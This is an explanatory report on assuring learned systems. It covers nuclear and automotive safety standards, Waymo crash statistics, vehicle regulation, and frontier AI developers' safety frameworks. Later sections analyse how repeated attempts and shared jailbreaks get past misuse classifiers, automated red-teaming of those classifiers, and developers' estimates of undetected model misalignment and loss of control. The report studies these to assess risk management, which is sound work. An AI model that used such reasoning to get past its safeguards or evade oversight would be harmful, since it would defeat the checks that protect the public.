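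The 1998 study group advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because their behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to validate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), co-written by a former member of the group, gives much the same reason for not relying on learned components today. Analysts at Sizewell B could compare the code with a specification, but a network's behaviour comes from training examples, and engineers can't yet understand its internal workings well enough for a comparable check. Much of the evidence that supplemented testing at Sizewell B is therefore missing for neural networks.

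Testing still works, because the 3 ÷ *n* formula doesn't depend on how the program was made. But the result applies only to the mix of inputs tested. Suppose a network fails on 1 in 100 inputs of a rare kind and never fails on others. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the test set, the network's failure probability is 1 in 100,000, but this rises to 1 in 1,000 if the kind makes up 10% of inputs in service. Khlaaf recommends that developers define an AI system's intended operating conditions before they assess its risks. She considers general-purpose models intractable to assess without such limits, because they have too many possible uses.

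It is hard to show that software is still reliable after a correction, and harder after a neural network is retrained. At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, nobody could approve changes to the protection software after commissioning, because it seemed infeasible to show that a change had not made the software less reliable. Those changes were at least visible in the code, whereas retraining can alter every number in a network. Unless there is other evidence that the network's behaviour has stayed the same, 30,000 successful tests of the old version are weak evidence that the new one is reliable.

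If each test took five minutes, a network retrained every month would need at least four machines to finish 30,000 tests before the next version arrived. Many networks run far faster, and for them the main limit is the supply of fresh, realistic cases with known correct answers. The cases must be fresh because a network trained on its own test cases may do well on them and badly elsewhere. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, recommends mapping how a self-learning system has changed from its original operation after each round of learning.

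Sizewell B's pairing of a complex system with a simple one applies better to AI. Valiaveedu calls the simple part a "Guardian Angel", a separate, deterministic system that takes over when the risk rises, so engineers don't need to evaluate the learning part in as much detail. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise prefer to surround AI components with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means.

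The learned component's error rate still matters with such a guard. If an AI controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses 1 in 10,000 of these, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours. If nobody knows the controller's error rate and the designer cautiously assumes one dangerous command an hour, the same guard lets one through every 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. The designer therefore needs at least a rough upper limit on how often the guard will have to act.

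The guard also needs a definite rule for recognising danger and some way to observe it. For a pressure vessel, a sensor and a fixed limit may be enough. A guard that keeps a vehicle away from pedestrians has to detect them, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this usually requires machine learning too. They suggest using different kinds of perception, restricting each to narrow conditions, and placing simpler guards around the learned ones. But if the driving network and the guard's network both learned mainly from pictures taken in clear weather, both may miss pedestrians in fog.

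## Self-driving cars

A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian because a part broke, or because every part worked and the software still didn't recognise the person. Carmakers use separate standards for the two cases. The older one, ISO 26262, appeared in 2011 and adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics in road vehicles. Engineers list the hazards and give each one a level that determines its safeguards.

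### Unintended braking on a motorway

Suppose a car's automatic emergency brake comes on at full force at 130 km/h with nothing ahead, and the car behind runs into it. An analyst scores this hazard on three scales:

| Score | Severity of injuries | Exposure (share of driving time) | Controllability (people who can avoid the harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very low | 99% or more |
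| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Under 1% | 90% to 99% |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | 1% to 10% | Under 90% |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

A rear-end crash at that speed can kill, so severity is 3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on motorways, so exposure is 4. The driver behind has a second or two to react, and if fewer than 90% of drivers would do so in time, controllability is 3. The levels in the standard's lookup table follow the sum of the three scores. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

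Another analyst could defend a lower level. If the hazard matters only when another car is close behind, and that is true for 5% of driving time, exposure falls to 3. If 95% of following drivers would brake in time, controllability falls to 2. The total is then 8, so the same brake needs only ASIL B. Both changes depend partly on how closely other cars follow, so making both may count the same fact twice. As with Boeing's assumption about its pilots, the analyst has to judge how people will react before calculating anything.

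The engineers then write a safety goal, for example:

> The car must not brake harder than a set limit, for longer than a set time, unless there is an obstacle ahead (ASIL D).

Safety goals also define a safe state and how quickly the car must reach it after a fault. In a car with a driver, the safe state can be to switch off automatic braking and show a warning. A driverless car can't do that, because nobody is there to brake instead. Failing to brake for a real obstacle is a separate hazard with its own goal, which becomes harder to meet if the car is made to brake less readily to prevent unneeded braking.

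### A number for hardware and methods for design

ISO 26262 gives numerical limits for random hardware faults:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failures that violate the goal, per hour | under 10⁻⁷ | under 10⁻⁷ | under 10⁻⁸ |
| Faults that are harmless alone or that a safety mechanism covers | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Remaining faults that don't stay hidden | 60% | 80% | 90% |

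The figures for ASIL B are only recommendations, and ASIL A has none. The percentages weight each fault by how often it occurs. Much like the redundancy rules in IEC 61508, they prevent a designer from meeting the hourly limit with very reliable parts and no monitoring.

If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year with brakes exactly at the ASIL D limit, hardware faults will make a car brake by mistake about three times a year across the fleet. The limit is ten times looser than the one for a catastrophic failure in an airliner.

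For design faults, ISO 26262 lists working methods instead of setting a permitted rate, and it grades how strongly it recommends each method at each ASIL. At ASIL D, it highly recommends software tests which show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own; at lower levels it only recommends them. It recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, only at ASIL C and D. The person who assesses an ASIL D system must be independent of the department that built it. As with the methods in IEC 61508, nobody has established what failure rate results from following these methods.

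Engineers can also divide an ASIL D goal between two independent elements, each developed to ASIL B. One could decide when to brake, while the other blocks the command unless a radar confirms an obstacle. The hardware as a whole still has to meet the ASIL D limits, and the engineers have to show that no single cause can make both elements fail.

### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. If a car's camera and computer work correctly and the code does what its designers specified, a missed pedestrian isn't a malfunction, even if the network misses one in a thousand.

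An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system changed its classification several times and predicted a new path for her each time. The human supervisor was looking away. Better hardware would not have helped, and the system would have passed tests against its specification.

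Carmakers wrote ISO 21448, published in 2022, for this kind of hazard. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns the hazards that remain when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a person pushing a bicycle, then improve the sensors, change the software or restrict where the car may drive. They must also use varied simulations and driving on public roads to search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of.

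Since nobody can show that this search is complete, the standard also requires an acceptance criterion, a statement of how much risk may remain. The company can choose to require that the car cause no more harm than human drivers or a comparable existing system, or that risk be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. The company then works out how much testing it needs to show that the car meets the criterion.

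The company might accept one serious rear-end crash from unintended braking per 10 million hours of driving. Suppose another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a crash in half of those, and 20% of the crashes are serious. One unintended braking in 100 then causes a serious crash, so the limit for unintended braking is once per 100,000 hours. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule for software tests, 300,000 hours of representative driving without an unintended braking would support that limit with 95% confidence. A hundred test cars could cover those hours by driving 3,000 each.

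These limits allow the car to brake by mistake a thousand times as often because of poor perception as because of broken hardware, although the danger to the driver behind is the same. The hardware limit comes from a table, while the perception limit is based on what the company considers acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard. Engineers turn the car's requirements into requirements for the neural network and its data, such as how often the network may miss a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van, and how many such scenes the training and test sets must contain. They then assemble the evidence into a safety case and keep monitoring the network in service. The document sets no general error rate for networks, so engineers must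 still derive an acceptable miss rate from the acceptance criterion for the whole car.

### Counting crashes

The whole-system alternative is to require that the car crash less often than human drivers do. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive to show this for deaths. Crashes in the United States then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet was no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

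Road testing is more practical than these figures suggested, because injuries are more common and can be compared much sooner, and because commercial fleets have grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers analyse 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. The peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

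The comparison group is human drivers in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in 2023. The researchers weighted human crash rates to match where and when Waymo drives. This matters because people crash more at night. On weekends between midnight and 4 a.m., their crash rates were between 2.7 and 6.2 times the average. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average driver. Against that adjusted benchmark, Waymo's rates were much lower:

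| Worst outcome of the crash | Difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious injury or death | −90% | −78% to −100% |

The study counts crashes regardless of fault. The confidence intervals cover chance but not errors in the benchmark, which can change the result. Until June 2025 companies had to report even slight contact, whereas about a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo points out that a fleet's record must be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad as it is.

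The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' research body, matched the reports differently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that only 22% might have been reported. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The preprint had not passed peer review by July 2026 and still relied on mileage published by Waymo, but the researchers had no stake in the result. The 68% figure is compatible with the larger reductions found elsewhere because it includes many crashes in which nobody was hurt.

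The preprint also reports that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often. In Waymo's own figures to June 2026, which cover 271 million miles, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Cars that brake unexpectedly would produce this pattern, but so would cars that avoid most other kinds of crash while other drivers remain as inattentive as ever. Waymo still had fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than expected, 88 compared with 169.

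None of this applies to other companies. According to Teoh and colleagues, those companies publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports, but that mix can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

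### What the record says about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. The Waymo did not contribute to the crash, but the death still counts if fault is ignored.

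At the 2016 national rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one or none about a fifth of the time, so a record of even one death wouldn't show whether the fleet is safer. The right benchmark is also uncertain. According to Waymo, drivers on ordinary streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately.

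Crashes that cause serious injury or death are the best substitute for a count of deaths alone. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes in 271 million miles, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Deaths probably fell too, since speeding and drunk driving cause many of them. But this assumes that serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal with driverless cars than with human drivers, and three crashes are too few to check that.

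### Average drivers and careful ones

A benchmark based on the average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Britain has chosen a stricter benchmark, the "careful and competent" driver. If impaired and distracted drivers covered 5% of all miles and caused 30% of crashes, the others would cover 95% of miles and cause 70% of crashes, a rate 26% below average. A self-driving car with a crash rate 20% below average would then reduce crashes overall but still fail the British test.

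Nobody can directly measure how often attentive, unimpaired drivers crash. Police reports record whether a driver who crashed was drunk, but no one knows how many miles people drive drunk without crashing. Waymo gives this as a reason for not calculating the rate. The exact figure may not matter for Waymo, because its cars would be worse than careful drivers on injury crashes only if careful drivers had them less than a fifth as often as the average driver. If a company's cars crashed only 20% or 30% less often than the average driver, the choice of benchmark would determine whether they counted as safer.

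### Who bears the remaining risk

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that average risk can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians die each year in a city, and self-driving cars cut occupant deaths to 20 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, so the cars would pass a test based on average risk even though a third more pedestrians die. Pedestrians get little of the benefit and never agreed to the exchange. The maintenance crew in the plant with three hazards had a similar complaint.

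The first reply is that the data so far show no such shift. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians when human drivers would have had 93, 9 with cyclists instead of 65, and 8 with motorcyclists instead of 43. This is good evidence for pedestrians as a whole, but it can't rule out a shift of risk onto smaller groups. If one of the 93 crashes would have involved a wheelchair user, and three of Waymo's 7 did, wheelchair users' risk would have tripled even though the total fell.

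Crash totals also leave out dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. Streetsblog USA (2026) mentions Waymo cars that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. A human driver can't excuse illegally passing a school bus by pointing to a good average safety record, and Koopman thinks a company shouldn't be able to either.

People who defend using average risk reply that blocking the cars in the example would lose 40 lives a year to save 10. This is a serious argument if the only choice is between using the cars and banning them. But in practice a company can often fix the fault that endangers pedestrians and update every car, while keeping most of the safety gain. A regulator could require better overall results and also cap the risk to each identifiable group that is large enough to measure. For smaller groups, it would have to rely on specific requirements, such as tests with wheelchairs,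 children and school buses.

### A target and a duty to go further

In 2021 a group of German software researchers proposed that the safety case for an AI component should argue two claims separately. The first is that the component meets a numerical target at a stated confidence level, and the second is that its developers have reduced the risk further wherever reasonably practicable.

The researchers' example is a robot that moves goods around a factory. The robot needs a network that recognises when a person signals it to go first, and a false detection could lead to a collision. The first claim is that the network wrongly sees this signal in no more than 1 case in *N*. The researchers would permit, for instance, a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly confirming that the network meets this target. If *N* is 1,000, that takes about 9,200 test cases without an error, compared with 3,000 at 95%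 confidence.

Neither claim is enough alone. A traffic-sign reader that gets 1 stop sign in 200 wrong may be the best anyone can build, but it would still be too dangerous for a car that relied on it, so the numerical target rules it out. But a target alone gives the company no reason to make the reader safer once it meets the target. The second claim does, as does Britain's rule for accident risk at reactors, and the standard it sets rises as technology improves.

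The claims also need different evidence. Only tests on fresh data can support the number. The measures developers take while building and analysing the network, such as trying other designs or adding difficult examples, support only the second claim. The researchers want developers to continue each measure until it stops producing reasonable improvement. They reject a fixed list of measures because the field changes quickly and nobody knows how much each measure reduces risk.

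That ignorance also weakens their second claim, since a company can hardly show that another measure isn't worth its cost without knowing what it would achieve. An assessor would probably compare the company with its competitors instead. Like other claims based on testing, the first claim holds only if the test cases resemble those in service. Still, the two arguments fail for different reasons, so requiring both makes it harder for a poor network to pass.

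### What the rules require in late 2026

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through national law, and Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that Canada, for example, still has to pass the necessary rules. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

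No. 185 isn't in force yet. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. Countries have six months from the date of the notice to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't realistically take effect before the end of January 2027.

According to Bennett Jones, manufacturers will have to show that their systems drive at least as safely as a careful, competent person, but the regulation sets no crash rate. Manufacturers must have

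- an audited safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle;
- a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads;
- continuous monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use;
- a recorder for safety data.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that the draft global text avoids a single performance figure. At a UN session in March, Japan's representative explained that both drafts rely more on processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One firm restriction bars cars from using a system that keeps learning and modifying itself on the road, Bennett Jones reports. This prevents each journey from invalidating earlier test results, though manufacturers can still retrain a network and release it as an update.

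European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, require the manufacturer to show that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" and to choose acceptance criteria. A footnote in an annex gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. This is a little over a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, which is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 25 miles an hour. Showing that a system meets the European figure by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

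Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the detailed rules are unfinished. The Act requires a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally". The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to CMS. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full framework should be ready by late 2027. Until then, companies can run trials and pilots.

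The draft requires vehicles to match careful and competent drivers and describes this standard in ten principles. For example, a vehicle should obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather and stay within the limits of its design. The sixth principle partly addresses Koopman's point, since it requires a vehicle to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", though this wording allows some increase.

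The UK government considered setting a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. It expects early fleets to be too small to produce statistically significant results, doubts the quality of some local crash records, and can get collision figures only after a vehicle is on the road. Fleet size is a strong reason because Britain has only about 5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles. Showing that a fleet does no worse would take some 600 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 150 years at 40,000 miles a year each.

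Examiners will judge how a vehicle drives, using a framework adapted from the human driving test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. A human test can be short because examiners already know a lot about how people behave. Someone who stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly stop for the next, whatever that pedestrian is wearing. A neural network may handle a hundred pedestrians well and miss one in an unusual coat, so the same test drive is weaker evidence of how it will drive in other situations.

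The draft assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. The Act requires the government to check this every year against the fleet's record, but in the early years that record will be too short to reveal anything except a large difference in crash rates.

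## Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models publish safety rules for themselves, usually called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with such frameworks. The frameworks do not set numerical targets. Britain also decided against a numerical target for self-driving cars, partly because early fleets will be small.

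A typical framework lists a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls these promises "if-then" commitments. The frameworks mainly allocate safeguards per hazard. Their thresholds work like the severity category that Boeing gave MCAS, in that a model gets too little protection if its developer rates its capabilities too low.

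### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version in force since 8 July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two, called High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) has one threshold that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

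| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices with known threats | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Higher threshold | Replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | None |
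| Standard for the safeguards | A "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | A safety case that the risk is manageable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance bodies |

At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises at least its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, Anthropic extends these protections to more kinds of use and advises policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic promises the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors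 do.

The same policy recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. At the higher threshold, even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or steal the model. Meeting this standard would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for systems that reach High capability, and also during development for those that reach Critical capability. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

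No company in the table ties its threshold to one fixed test with a pass mark. Anthropic's policy specified its evaluations in advance until October 2024, when the company concluded that such tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early. Its experts now weigh test results and other evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests meant to warn it before a model reaches the threshold.

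Each company sets its own threshold, tests its own model, chooses the safeguards and accepts the result. Reactor owners and aircraft manufacturers do much of the same work, but a regulator has to approve it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve a Risk Report only if its case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models make much of the danger unavoidable.

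The Russian trade-press report *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026) cites the Financial Times as saying that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026. Other teams took over its work on biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI's safety framework stayed in place.

### Words in place of probabilities

None of the three frameworks states a permitted probability of catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how rare such harm must be. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm but doesn't quantify it. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but didn't specify those levels.

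The thresholds are similarly vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 10,000 novices who wanted to build a weapon, that could be one person or all 10,000.

Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims about misalignment (a model having goals its developers didn't intend) in words rather than numbers. According to the report, severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

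Readers can interpret those phrases as very different numbers. If one reader takes "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 70%, the chance that such a model exists and the safeguards wouldn't stop it is 0.3%. A reader who chooses 10% and 55% gets 4.5%, 15 times as much. Other claims in the report lower the estimated risk further, for example that the models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, but the report doesn't give numbers for those either.

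A numerical risk estimate can be badly wrong, as it was when Space Shuttle managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. But Feynman could check that figure against the record of earlier rockets, which would have been impossible with a phrase like "somewhat likely".

### The developers' reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the technology changes too quickly for it to specify in detail yet which tests will show that a model has crossed a future threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Earlier versions of its policy attached a list of required controls to each safety level. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to say what case a developer should have to make, and which attackers that case should cover. It has therefore moved from prescribed safeguards towards safety cases rather than numerical targets.

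The second reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks everyone should do. Competition may explain why a company would refuse to promise a fixed level of risk, but not why it couldn't state the level it is aiming for.

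In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because developers' choices change the risk. He is right about that, but a reliability target doesn't assume a fixed probability, and the limit for airliners exists because designers' choices change how often systems fail.

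Attackers are a better reason for doubting a simple target. A classifier that misses 1 dangerous request in 1,000 has the same failure rate as a valve that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but unlike a pressure surge, a person who is blocked can deliberately try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Closing the account after 20 attempts lowers the chance to 2%, but an attacker who can open 50 accounts is back at 63%. Once someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, other people can use it too.

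Anthropic's standard is that jailbreaks should be hard to use "reliably" and "sustainably". Its 2024 plan for ASL-3 relied on four layers: access controls, classifiers that act during the conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. A probability could still describe the whole arrangement, for example the chance that a determined team gets useful help within a year. Estimating it would require assumptions about how many teams try and how hard they try.

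Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to attack its biological-weapons classifiers and compared the results with those of outsiders who had worked for rewards between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the outsiders' combined findings, and Anthropic declared the goal met in October.

Such a comparison shows who is better at finding jailbreaks, but not how many are left. The overlap between the two sets of findings could give a rough estimate. If the automated system found 40 jailbreaks, the outsiders found 30, and 20 were the same, the standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together they found 50, so about ten would remain. The real number would probably be higher, because both sides tend to find the easy ones first.

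### A score for each framework

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. In the table, "best combined" is the score a company would get by adopting, for each criterion, the strongest practice in any of the frameworks.

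| Area | Median | Best combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The second row includes risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to express it as a probability and a severity, and then translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds. In each pair, the first threshold is for how dangerous the model is, and the second is for how well the safeguards must work if the model reaches the first. For example, if a model helps novices score above a certain level on a test of laboratory planning, the classifiers might have to block 99.9% of dangerous requests. The company should also explain why meeting the second threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance.

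Defining a risk tolerance is the step from a target for the whole plant to a limit for each hazard and then to a safety integrity level (SIL) for each safety function. Every company scored below 25% on this step. The frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on dangers already identified. This is the most serious weakness for a per-hazard allocation, which covers only identified hazards. On loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, most frameworks described open research questions instead of safeguards.

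The study scores whether a commitment appears in the text, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Its benchmark is a framework that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had proposed with others earlier in 2025, and a reader who rejects that framework has little reason to accept the percentages. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their rules or practices since. But the finding on risk tolerance is easy to check, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy still gives no figure for it.

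### What the law adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than most companies' own safety frameworks. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

For each of these risks, a company has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company also has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not go ahead until it is.

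The decision must include a safety margin for abilities that grow after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. If a company's next tier starts at a test score of 50%, and its past tests have understated models' abilities by up to 10 points, it should act at 40%. Anthropic's first policy had such a margin, a sixfold buffer for growth in the scale of its models. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine the right size for the buffer.

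The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may give the estimates in words rather than numbers. It also lets each company set its own acceptance criterion. EU vehicle rules do much the same for self-driving cars, though they suggest a figure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, test models itself and restrict or recall them. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

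California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Such a law gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps separate documents for legal requirements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding rules for models the company uses internally.

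### Threshold decisions in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, places the model between the two chemical and biological thresholds. The ASL-3 protections therefore apply, but their extension to more kinds of use does not.

The distinction between the two levels matters a lot, and the higher one is very hard to test. To reach it, a model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Suppose 10% of well-funded teams could complete a harmless version of the task without the model and 30% with it. A trial would need about 60 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. No company is likely to find 120 such teams, so the decision rests on smaller tests and expert opinion. Anthropic had also reworded this threshold in May, saying the new version better matched the threat it was worried about.

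Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. On 8 July the company revised the definition so that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

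METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the decision that followed, with access to a private version of the Risk Report and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

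On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). According to the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that model probably doesn't meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they show that whether the threshold is met depends heavily on interpretation.

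The consequences of reaching this threshold are also less firm than "if-then" suggests. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development and outside review, but it calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals and "not hard commitments". It promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

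On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It had rated all its earlier models High or lower. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

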